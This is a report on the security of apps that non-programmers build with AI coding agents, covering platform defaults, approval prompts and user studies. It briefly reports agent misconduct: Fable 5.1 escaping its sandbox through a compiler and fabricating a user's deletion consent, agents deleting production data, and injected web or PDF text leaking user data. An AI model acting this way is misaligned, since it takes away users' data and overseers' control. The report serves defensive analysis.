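Rules meant to stop an agent from sending out private data may have gaps. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. Unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions, a gap in a fixed rule can be closed completely once someone finds it.

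An agent may also leave a sandbox without an attacker's involvement. During an outside partner's test, Fable 5.1 could send code to a compiler (a program that translates code) running outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test. But like the agents that deleted production data, the model was only trying to complete its task.

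Read-only access is simpler and prevents accidental deletion. It suits an agent that reports on bookings but not one that makes them. It protects less well against leaks, as Willison warned in the Supabase case, because the data may leave by another route.

A service can also offer access between read-only and full, permitting some changes and forbidding others. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't determine which actions it may take there. For the salon, this could mean allowing the assistant to move one customer's appointment but never to delete the table. The assistant would remain nearly as useful, but someone has to list the permitted actions for each app.

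### What people do with approval prompts

Approval prompts take up the user's attention, but they don't appear to make the agent less useful, since it can still do anything the user agrees to. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that this attention runs out quickly. Users approve 97% of the prompts, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

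Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the classifier had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a real app. They were also professionals, and makers would probably find dangerous commands harder to recognize. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

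Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

Many users avoid the permission prompts, which can't protect people who find them annoying enough to turn off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about commands.

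People object more often when the question is easier to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections surely concern features rather than safety. But a hairdresser who can't evaluate a deletion command can still evaluate the sentence "I will delete all bookings from before June". A platform could ask her about the few actions that matter, in words that describe the consequence.

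The approval also has to come from the person. In one case inside Anthropic, software required a user's explicit consent before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user never wrote. Anthropic found such circumvention in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A button that only the user can press would prevent this failure, because the agent could not give the consent itself.

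Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks, and still missed 7% after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped improve it. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking users for constant approval, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that it could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. Anthropic itself still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is sound advice for engineers but doesn't help makers much.

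### Protection without configuration

Whether makers benefit from any of these limits depends mostly on what is on when they start.

| Service | Limit | Does it apply without configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on individual and team plans | Auto mode | Yes, for new sessions since August 2026 unless the user or an administrator chose another mode |
| Claude Cowork | Probes for planted instructions | Yes, always |
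| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | No, the user has to turn it on |
| Salesforce Agentforce | No links to untrusted web domains | Yes, since a leak that researchers reported in 2025 |
| Notion's agents | Choice of connected outside services | No, each user decides |
| Supabase's MCP server | Read-only access to one project | Only with the recommended settings |
| Lovable | Approval before the agent changes data structures or access rules | No, the default is "always allow" |

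Agentforce and Notion's agents are closest to what a non-programmer would assemble from ready-made parts. Salesforce had a list of trusted domains before the leak, but one had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected the list and added the restriction on links. A customer could hardly have discovered the expired domain, so only Salesforce could have prevented the leak.

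Notion left more to its users, who could connect its agents to their email and other services. When the agents appeared in September 2025, a researcher showed that hidden text in a PDF could make one send out a list of clients. Willison observed that the people choosing whether to connect these services were unlikely to understand the danger.

The limits that apply automatically mostly check what an agent reads or does. None of those in the table restricts an assistant to the records of the customer it is answering, and Tenable's Copilot Studio agent also lacked that restriction. A service could enforce it only if it could identify the customer and their records, so the maker would at least have to connect the assistant to the app's login.

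## Interviews, surveys and experiments with the people who build

Few researchers have watched non-programmers build an app, and the participants in experiments that measured security could program. The evidence about non-programmers comes mainly from a handful of videos, one survey and an experiment on data analysis. It gives some idea of how they check their work, and therefore of which failures they could notice before publishing.

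### Five hours without opening a file

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 20 vibe coders through their existing YouTube videos instead of recruiting participants. The researchers searched for "vibe coding" and later for "no experience" and "0 experience" to find novices. Seven of the vibe coders built software on camera, using 254 prompts in about 16 hours, and the other 13 talked about their experiences or gave advice.

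Five of the 20 had no formal training as programmers. Only two of them built something on camera, and one of the two had a technical background that suited the project. The other, who is the best match for a maker, spent almost five hours on a web app, mostly with Claude Code, and never opened a file. Of this person's 79 prompts, 43 contained a copied error message, and 31 consecutive prompts over an hour contained nothing else. The streamer envied senior developers, who would know what the message meant.

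Pasting in error messages is risky for someone who can't read the resulting changes, because the agent may remove a protection to make the error go away. This happened often in the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues.

The streamer had doubts about the AI system but still switched on a mode that let it run commands without approval. "I assume the AI knows what it's doing," the streamer said, while complaining about getting the same errors again. Chou and colleagues call this unwilling trust. Someone who can't fix the problem alone has little choice but to let the agent continue.

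Four of the five professionals who built on camera read at least some of the code, but neither of the two non-professionals read any. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) likewise reports that nine of the 13 experienced developers observed at work carefully reviewed every change.

Some non-programmers do know about the dangers. Ten of the 20 vibe coders criticized vibe coding for its security risks, including two of the five without formal training. One of these two had asked professional developers to look for security problems.

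People who broadcast their work may behave differently from non-programmers working alone. One professional accepted changes without reading them because that was part of the show, and viewers sometimes suggested solutions. The videos show what some vibe coders do, but they are too few and too unusual for estimating how common these practices are.

### What non-programmers report

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. A third were professional developers, a third were novices, and a third (54) were non-developers with no formal programming training or professional experience. Only 17 of the non-developers had built web or mobile apps. They more often made hobby projects or small scripts, and ChatGPT was by far their most common tool.

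Non-developers and professionals both tended to agree that AI-generated code looks correct but hides deeper problems. They differed more in what they did about those problems. Non-developers were more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code, and to ask the AI system again instead of looking for the fault themselves. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

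Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", and present it as a hypothesis because their data were self-reported. Their questions about quality were also general, so the hairdresser could agree that AI-generated code is often flawed without suspecting that her customers can read each other's bookings. When asked what would make the code easier and safer to use or trust, participants mostly wanted it to work reliably. Safety, privacy and risk control formed the least common of four themes in their answers.

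People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Most survey participants disagreed that they run AI-generated code without checking it. But an earlier review by Fawzy and colleagues of 518 first-hand accounts from 101 blogs, forums and other informal sources found that skipped testing and uncritical trust were widespread. Those sources may overrepresent people with dramatic stories, so these habits could be more common than the survey suggests but less common than the review does.

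A more basic limit of surveys and interviews is that participants can't report security leaks they don't know about. A maker whose bookings table is open to strangers can truthfully answer that she tested her app and that it works.

### Testing from one's own account

All three groups in the survey tended to agree that they run the code once to see if it works and ask the AI system to find or fix its own mistakes. Non-developers also tended to agree that they "test or review" the code carefully, but someone who had clicked through every page of an app without reading its code could agree with that statement.

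The vibe coders who never read code on camera judged their apps by what appeared on the screen and what the AI system told them. The streamer with the 79 prompts asked the AI system where to find the app's administration page and whether an error was important enough to fix. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), a study of novices at a hackathon, found a comparable divide between teams of only computer science students, who fixed bugs in the generated code by hand, and teams with mixed backgrounds, who often used tools such as Lovable to explore ideas and create the visible part of an app.

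Trying an app in this way shows whether it works for the tester, but not whether the database would send the same data to a stranger. Asking the AI system to check its own work is a weak substitute, since it barely reduced the flaws in the replay experiment.

It is unknown how many makers ever try their app as a stranger would. Fawzy and colleagues didn't ask about it, and Chou and colleagues grouped all checks of outputs and error messages into one category.

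*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. It follows a professor of primary-school studies who built an app for managing school trips. She had completed an online AI course, wrote a specification, tested the app and had its bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The paper concludes that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help. Her experience supports this for functions that a user can see, but she is an enthusiastic and skilled user of AI tools and a co-author of the paper. Correcting the bugs she noticed is also weak evidence about faults that wouldn't show up in her own use of the app.

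### Confidence in insecure code

The best-known experiment on security and AI assistance is older than vibe coding. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five programming tasks, such as encrypting a text or adding an entry to a database. They randomly assigned 33 participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, not the current coding agent of the same name. The other 14 worked without it. On four of the five tasks, participants with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure.

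These participants were quite unlike makers. They had to pass a test on reading a loop, a basic piece of code that repeats an action, and 85% were university students. They wrote short functions and decided which of the assistant's suggestions to copy into them, whereas a maker asks for a whole app and may never see its code. The experiment therefore can't show whether makers would be even more overconfident because they can't inspect the code, or less so because they know they can't.

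Other experiments have found less harm, including two summarized in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). In a study of 58 students, Sandoval and colleagues found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that GitHub Copilot made their code more secure, but only on more complex problems.

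Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers hired through a freelancing website. Each developer completed one task with Copilot and a different one without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let an app read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Copilot helped the developers write working code but did not make it significantly more secure. All the developers knew the researchers would evaluate security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts. Many didn't realize their finished code was insecure.

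The experiments disagree about whether an assistant makes code less secure, but Perry's and Mousavi's results both show misplaced confidence. If professionals who expect a security evaluation rarely ask for secure code, makers probably ask for it even less often.

### Whether warnings and training work

No published study appears to have tested whether security warnings, checklists or short training change what makers publish. Related evidence comes from people who could program, or who were checking something other than an app.

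For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited 28 marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. The participants read plain-language explanations of how an AI system had analyzed sales data and listed any shortcomings. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some hard to notice. The three best performers in each round could earn a $6 bonus on top of $8.

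In the first round, some of the flaws that could have led to bad business decisions went unnoticed by all ten participants. Participants were better at spotting explicit errors than the AI's omissions. This is discouraging for app security, because a missing permission check is also an omission, and the maker of an app has no written explanation in which to look for it.

A clearer layout helped participants notice one simple mistake. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this in the original text, and eight of nine noticed it when the explanation was divided into steps. Only four of nine noticed it when each step also included technical alternatives. The groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain. Everyone saw the warning, so the study can't show how much it helped.

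| Study | Participants | Could they program? | Did the researchers measure code security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | 20 vibe coders on YouTube | 15 professionals, 5 without formal training | No |
| Fawzy and colleagues | 162 survey participants | 54 non-developers, 54 novices, 54 professionals | No |
| Virk and Liu | 28 marketing and sales professionals | Not professionally | No |
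| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, mostly students | Yes | Yes, for short functions |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professional developers | Yes | Yes, for parts of two small programs |

None of these studies measured the security of an app that a non-programmer had built.

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examines real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. In 69 of them, ChatGPT volunteered security information, and in 14 of those (20%) the developer asked more about it. One developer, for example, asked for a safer version of a database query. Some of the others may have fixed their code without replying. Most of ChatGPT's remarks were also too general to act on, such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind.

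*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that warned ordinary ChatGPT and Claude users about risks during their conversations. Participants saw the warnings for about a week and rated how helpful they were. The researchers caution that they can't tell whether the warnings changed people's behavior, or whether people would still pay attention once the novelty wore off.

An app platform could answer the question directly by randomly showing some makers a specific warning or a five-minute lesson before they publish, then comparing how many apps in each group have open tables.

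### Should makers learn security?

The security company Kaspersky believes makers can learn to protect themselves, and its guide *How to mitigate vibe-coding risks* offers tips for non-technical creators. Fawzy and colleagues want education to cover how to evaluate AI-generated code as well as how to write prompts.

Dor Zvi of RedAccess, by contrast, doubts that educating everyone is feasible. Abdullahi (2026), in *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*, also quotes his concern about employees who use such apps for their company "without getting any permission". An employer can hardly train people in time if it doesn't know they are building apps. Koul (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, argues for giving non-technical builders templates and a harness that are secure by default, though he also advises caution with an agent's permission requests.

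Almost anyone can learn a few simple lessons. A maker who opens the published app in a browser where she isn't logged in can discover that a staff roster is visible to everyone. But to find an open bookings table, the hairdresser would have to examine what the database returns, and learning to do that takes much more than a short list of tips.

Makers can also easily learn to ask for security in the prompt. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) built six apps with and without a section of security requirements in the prompt. The section reduced the confirmed findings from 51 to 24. Makers could copy such a section without understanding it, but someone would first have to tell them to do so.

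Deeper skill seems to come with practice. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, people who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often. When the researchers controlled for such habits, whether someone was a non-developer or a professional no longer predicted how often they checked. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) also links vibe coding skill to achievement in computer science. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching a maker to program would make her apps safer, or suggest that a short course could replace years of practice.

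On technical checks, Zvi's position fits the evidence better, because even professionals who knew that security mattered rarely asked for it. But nobody has tested a good short course with makers and found that it fails, so the case against education is also incomplete.

Makers still have to decide who should see which data. The result with the $1,000 price suggests they may be able to do this without technical training if the question is clear enough.

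## What platforms changed and what the changes did

People who can't judge a security setting usually leave it as it is, so default settings matter more for them than for programmers. Since 2025, Lovable, Supabase and Replit have changed their defaults, in some cases after a public failure. Their announcements describe the changes in detail but contain almost no evidence that fewer apps leak or lose data as a result.

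### Lovable's scans

The security scan that Lovable introduced in spring 2025 checked only whether Supabase's access controls were on, according to the vulnerability report that Albergotti describes. A bookings table would therefore have passed the scan even if its access rule was always true.

In June 2025, eleven days after CVE-2025-48757 became public, Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025) announced two additions to the platform. One was Supabase's Security Advisor, which lists likely mistakes in a database's settings. The other was an AI reviewer that reads the whole app for problems such as server functions that anyone can call. Lovable acknowledged that the scan sometimes missed incorrect database rules.

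The next big change came on June 1, 2026, when Lovable replaced a scan that took several minutes with one that takes 10 to 15 seconds and runs in the background whenever someone publishes. *How Lovable protects your apps automatically* (Lovable, 2026) presents automatic scanning as new, but the company had already written in 2025 that it scanned apps automatically before publishing. The older scan may have depended on a setting. This uncertainty makes the effect of automatic scanning harder to measure, because a before-and-after comparison needs a clear start date.

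By December 2026, Lovable had two groups of checks. One runs automatically, and the other, which the company also calls the deep scan, reads all of the app's code.

| Fault | First scan, 2025 | Automatic checks, December 2026 | Deep scan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with RLS off | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rule that is always true | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Server function that doesn't check the caller's permission | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
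| Faulty login logic | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Secret key left in the code | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

"Covered" means only that Lovable designed the scan to look for the fault. The automatic checks now address the main weakness of the first scan, but 77% of the access-control failures in the audit by Deng and colleagues were in server code, which only the deep scan reads.

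The deep scan is free and usually takes 3 to 13 minutes. It doesn't run automatically as the maker works, so she has to know she needs it. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can schedule it. Lovable starts the scan itself when an app offers its tools to outside AI agents without requiring a sign-in.

Repairs are also optional. Lovable can fix some findings automatically while the maker builds, but someone has to turn this on, and the repairs use paid credits. Each building request covers at most three findings, all from the automatic checks. Problems that only the deep scan finds need a separate request.

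Lovable has published one result for these changes. Its scanner now stores which findings a maker has dismissed or explained, and in the company's tests this "security memory" reduced ignored findings by about 20%. The figure doesn't measure how many published apps became safer. Ignored findings could fall because the scanner raises fewer false alarms, or because it stops reporting real leaks that makers wrongly dismissed.

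### New tables start closed

Supabase changed the default access to new tables. Until 2026, it automatically gave signed-in users and anonymous visitors grants to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the main part of the database. Grants are general rights that the database checks before it applies any RLS rules. If the maker or the AI system forgot to enable RLS, the table was open to anyone as soon as it was created.

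Under the new default, a table starts without grants, so Supabase's public interface, the Data API, refuses requests for it. In its changelog, Supabase (2026) said owners of new projects could choose this behavior from April 28, 2026. It began rolling out as the default for all new projects on May 30, over a few weeks, and would apply to existing projects on October 30. Tables created before the change keep their access.

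The changelog announced the October step in advance. *Is your Lovable, Bolt or Cursor app leaking keys or data?*, an Abbi Labs page advertising a scanner, says the step took effect on that date. Supabase's guide to row-level security appears to describe the earlier default, because it says that new tables in existing projects start with every privilege.

Supabase explains that when it launched, a person reviewed each database change and turned on RLS. Now agents and AI platforms create many tables that nobody reviews. The new default applies to tables however they are created, while the earlier RLS default covered only those made by hand in the dashboard.

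If the hairdresser forgets a step, she now gets an error instead of a data leak. Her bookings page fails without a grant, so she notices the problem.

The error could also lead to a new mistake, because the message includes the exact command that would grant the missing access, so that an agent can fix the fault itself. In Supabase's example, the command lets anonymous visitors read the table. If an agent runs such a command without turning on RLS, strangers can again read the whole table, but not change it. Deng and colleagues found many repairs of this kind in their audit. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, RLS and the access rules as a unit, and offers agents a set of instructions that includes the grant.

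App platforms can also determine how much the change helps. Supabase advises companies that create databases for their own customers to add the grants, RLS and rules together. A platform that adds only the grants would bring back the old problem for all its users. Lovable's built-in backend runs on Supabase's open-source software, so a new default in Supabase's own service may not automatically apply there.

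Supabase stopped letting anyone with an app's public key request a description of the app's public interface, including the available tables. The change took effect on March 11 for new projects and April 8 for all projects, according to Supabase's list of changes (2026). It didn't close any tables, so a stranger who guesses that a table is called "users" can still request it.

Hiding the list also makes open tables harder to count from outside. A scanner that used to read the names of all tables now has to guess them or find them in the app's code, so it may find fewer open tables even if just as many exist.

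### Separate data for testing

Replit's main change after the July 2025 deletion was to give each app separate databases for its draft and live versions. This protects a maker even if the agent ignores her instructions and she can't understand its commands.

The best evidence for separating test and production databases is the offline reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, in which no agent wiped the production records when the tests used a temporary database. But 15 sessions without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 18%. The experiment also tested only the general principle, not Replit's own software.

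Keeping separate test and live databases helps only while the agent has no access to the live one. At PocketOS, an agent working on a test copy found a key that also gave it access to the live database.

Supabase addressed the problem of overly powerful keys on October 6, 2026, by making narrower access tokens available to everyone. An owner can now limit a token to chosen projects and to the permissions a task needs. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had wanted something similar from Railway. The change protects a maker only if she, or the tool that creates her token, sets those limits.

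### Private projects and public apps

Lovable has made projects, including their code and chats, private by default, but it has not done the same for published apps. Before November 6, 2025, projects on the free plan were public by default, and only paying customers could change this. From that date, new projects on every plan were by default visible only to members of the maker's workspace, according to Lovable's help pages. In December, the company applied this default to all workspaces.

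On April 22, 2026, two days after the press reported that strangers could read other customers' chats, Lovable ended public projects and made the remaining ones private. Unlike a new default, this change also covered old projects whose owners did nothing. A maker can still turn on "public remixing", which lets anyone with the link copy the project and read the code in the copy, including any key stored there.

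Published apps are still open to everyone on Lovable and, for individuals, on Replit.

| Setting | Default in December 2026 | Some narrower choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable, project | Members of the workspace | Invited people only, on Business and Enterprise plans |
| Lovable, published app | Anyone with the link | Invited people on every plan |
| Replit, app published from a personal workspace | Anyone with the link | Shared password or invited people |
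| Replit, app published from an organization's workspace | A private option | Invited people only |

Lovable now lets makers on its Free and Pro plans publish an app to invited people only. In an earlier help page, it told makers to restrict an app by adding a login, and offered workspace-only publishing on the Business and Enterprise plans. With the new option, someone who builds a staff roster for five colleagues can keep strangers out without asking the AI system to write a login, which might contain mistakes.

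Replit's current instructions require a maker who chose the wrong audience for an app to unpublish it, choose another audience and publish it again. In May 2026, Replit's Amjad Masad had told Axios that a single click was enough.

Making apps private by default would probably have prevented many of the exposures that RedAccess found, such as internal tools that employees had published to the whole web. It would do less for the hairdresser, who would have to make her app public on the first day so that customers could reach it. From then on, its safety would depend on the database rules. A platform could prevent some mistakes by asking whether the app is for customers or only for staff, which most makers can answer.

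### Stopping keys before they leak

People used to ask Lovable's AI system to write secret keys directly into an app's code, where visitors might find them. In June 2025 the company reported that it was blocking about 1,200 such keys a day.

This is better evidence than a count of warnings, because a key that never enters the code can't leak from it. But Lovable didn't say how many keys got past the block, so the figure doesn't give a success rate. Some of the 1,200 may also have been test keys or repeated attempts by the same person.

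Lovable now detects when someone pastes a key into the chat and helps them store it on the server. This kind of block suits makers well because it comes with a working alternative. The hairdresser still gets her online payments without needing to understand why the key was in the wrong place. During building, Replit also checks the files its agent changes for keys written into the code, although it describes this as a lightweight check rather than a full review.

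Neither measure helps with a key that has already leaked, which stays dangerous until the issuing service cancels it. GitGuardian's retest of old secrets suggests that many owners never request cancellation.

A service could cancel leaked keys automatically instead of waiting for their owners to do it. Any app still using a cancelled key would stop working until somebody replaced the key. If the key can charge customers' cards or read a whole database, that interruption is probably less harmful than leaving the key active. Lovable's figure covers only keys it stopped before they leaked, so it doesn't show how well automatic cancellation works.

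### Warnings, blocks and safe defaults

Warnings often fail even with professional software developers. Firebase, Google's service for app developers, lets apps talk directly to a database and relies on access rules to protect the data, much as Supabase does. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) describes a research team's search for Firebase apps without proper rules. The team found about 900, which exposed records including 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords.

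The researchers then contacted the owners, and only 24% of those contacted released a fix. UpGuard found signs of personal data in 9,104 Supabase databases. If the owners of those databases fixed them at the same rate, about 6,900 would stay open.

That projection is only a rough guide. An unexpected email from a stranger is easy to mistake for spam. A warning in Lovable's publishing window should work better because it comes from a company the maker already uses and includes a button that starts a repair. But the Firebase sites often belonged to development teams, which could at least understand the message, while makers who want to fix the problem may be unable to tell whether the repair worked.

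A block keeps the app offline until the finding is gone, so it doesn't depend on the maker's response in the same way. It does depend on the accuracy of the check. If a scanner flags an always-true rule on a table of prices, the block stops a harmless app, and the maker may learn to see such findings as obstacles. Lovable lets makers ignore a finding and give a reason such as "I accept this risk", after which the finding no longer counts as open. If ignoring a finding also lifts the block, a maker can publish the app without fixing the problem.

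Blocking is also rare where makers need it most. Outside new Enterprise workspaces, Lovable users have to find the setting and turn it on themselves.

Safe defaults have an advantage over both because they work before anyone has found a fault. Supabase's closed tables protect a maker whose AI system left out access rules, even if no scan ever runs. But somebody eventually has to open the table to make the app work, and from then on protection depends on whether the access rule is correct.

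The measures therefore work best in combination. A platform could create each new table closed, open it only with an owner-only rule in place, and block publication if a later repair weakened that rule. It would keep warnings for questions only the maker can answer, such as whether a list of names is meant to be public.

No published trial appears to have compared these measures on the same kind of app. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which an automatic classifier blocked far more commands than the testers who were asked for approval. This supports automatic blocking over approval prompts, but a dangerous command may be easier to recognize than a wrong database rule.

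### Why leaks persist after the changes

Thousands of Lovable apps still sent out email addresses after more than a year of scanning, according to Crissy Field's findings of November 2026. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the scans failed, partly because old apps stay online. A site published with Lovable has no fixed expiry date and keeps showing the version its maker last published. The automatic checks run when someone opens the publishing window, so an app from early 2025 whose maker never came back may never have gone through a later check.

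Lovable may unpublish an abandoned app in a free workspace if the app has no custom domain and, for about a year, nobody has visited or edited it and the workspace owner hasn't logged in. A leaking app that still has visitors doesn't meet these conditions, although it is probably more dangerous than one nobody visits.

In November 2026 Lovable's head of security set out a plan to suspend apps whose owners leave flaws unrepaired. Suspension could protect people's data even when the owner ignores every message, which the Firebase result suggests is common. It would also make false alarms more serious, because the hairdresser could lose a day's bookings if her app were suspended over a harmless price list, whereas a warning takes her only a few minutes to deal with.

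The number of apps has also grown quickly. CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable*, a repost of a company announcement from mid-2026, reports 50 million projects, and Futurum's *Lovable Eats Its Own Cooking at 42M Visitors a Month* refers to more than 60 million apps by August. With this growth, the number of leaking apps can rise even if each new app is less likely to leak.

Suppose makers publish 100,000 apps in one year and 10% of them leak. The next year, a better scan cuts the rate for new apps to 5%, but makers publish 300,000 of them. The web now contains 25,000 leaking apps, 10,000 from the first year and 15,000 from the second. That is two and a half times as many as before, although the scan has prevented 15,000 leaks.

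The dates in Crissy Field's sample don't solve this problem. The web archive covers December 2025 to September 2026, which includes months before and after Lovable's new scan and Supabase's new default for new projects, but KIberblick gives one total for the whole period. Splitting that total by month would not be enough either, because a crawler can save a page long after its maker published it.

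A drop in the number of leaks would be just as hard to interpret. Newer AI models may write better database rules without help from the platform, and Supabase may have made open tables harder to find by hiding the list of tables.

### A comparison that would tell

Researchers could measure the effect of a changed default by comparing apps published shortly before and shortly after the change. They would need to test both groups in the same way and at the same age, for example 30 days after publication. They would also need to count every app with a database, including those that show nothing until a user logs in.

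Supabase's change is well suited to this. Researchers could compare projects created in April 2026 with projects created in July, leaving out the weeks when Supabase was phasing in the new default. The October step allows a closer comparison, between tables created in the same project before and after October 30, because the maker and the app would be the same. However, a table added late in a project may serve a different purpose from the first ones.

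A study would need about 430 apps in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the share of leaking apps from 10% to 5%. Palmer and Low tested 1,645 apps in March 2025, so a study of this size is feasible. Running their script on newly published showcase apps could also provide a baseline, as long as Lovable still chooses those apps in a similar way.

The AI models changed during the same months, so the researchers would also need apps that the new default didn't affect, such as apps built with the same tools on another company's database. Suppose the leak rate fell from 12% to 5% on Supabase and from 12% to 9% elsewhere. Better models and other general changes would explain about three points of the fall on Supabase, and the new default would explain the other four. This assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the new default.

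The platforms could get a clearer answer with less work. Lovable has records of when each app first went online, which warnings its maker saw and whether she chose "Publish anyway". It could turn on blocking for a random half of new free workspaces and compare the number of open tables in the two halves a month later. This would also show how many makers give up on publishing, a drawback that outside researchers can't see.

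### Who is responsible

Lovable gives users two different messages about security. In its June 2026 announcement, it told people who build alone, "You don't need to know what RLS policies are". In its documentation, it tells them, "You are still responsible for your app's security", and recommends a professional review for apps that handle sensitive data. The documentation also requires users to make sure their app is secure enough for its purpose, according to KIberblick, but someone who doesn't know what RLS is would struggle to judge that.

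Lovable disputed CVE-2025-48757 on the grounds that users are responsible for securing their apps, and Replit's terms hold users responsible for the code its agent writes. Such terms can determine whether the platform or its customer pays for a failure, but they don't bind the people whose data leaks, who usually have no contract with the platform.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role, regardless of technical skill. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hairdresser is the controller of her customers' booking data. If an employee builds an app for work, the controller is normally the employer.

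A company that hosts the hairdresser's database is normally a processor. The GDPR requires both the hairdresser, as controller, and the host to protect the data with measures suited to the risk, so the host can't transfer its whole duty by declaring the customer responsible. A company that writes the code but never handles the data is neither a controller nor a processor of that data. Lovable's duties may therefore differ between an app on its built-in backend and one connected to the maker's own Supabase account. It is less clear how far a host's duty extends to a faulty access rule that its own AI system wrote for a customer who couldn't check it.

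According to KIberblick, the law also requires a controller to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it, and exposed personal data can count as a breach. A processor that notices the breach first must tell the controller without undue delay. These deadlines start only when somebody knows about the breach, so they do little for an exposed database table that nobody has noticed. A maker may also not realize that a message from a security researcher has started a deadline.

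Albergotti argues for a different division of responsibility, in which platforms run vibe-coded apps inside a sandbox that limits the damage they can do, and customers bear the consequences if they take an app outside it to build a business. This would give makers a clear boundary but make their apps less capable. The boundary would be hard to draw in the hairdresser's case, because her app is a business from the first booking and she has no plans to leave the platform.

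Insurance can pay for some failures without first deciding who was at fault. In August 2026 Lovable obtained a certificate under AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's security standard for AI agents, before any other coding agent platform had done so. *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard has 51 requirements, including ones on the handling of secret keys, secure defaults for generated code and human oversight. Outside specialists must test the system every quarter by attacking it.

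The certificate comes with insurance through Lloyd's of London that covers customers of the certified agent against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. Stan argues that this creates stronger accountability than a voluntary code, because someone loses money if the controls fail. The insurance doesn't settle who is legally at fault, but it makes someone contractually responsible for the cost.

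Stan describes the certificate as part of an effort to win over companies' purchasing departments. It covers the agent, not each app that customers make with it. If the hairdresser's bookings leaked through an always-true rule, the insurance might not pay, depending on the terms of the policy, including whether the insurer treats the rule as the agent's failure or her own choice. Her customers would have to rely on data protection law or a claim against her, because the insurance covers only the platform's direct customers.
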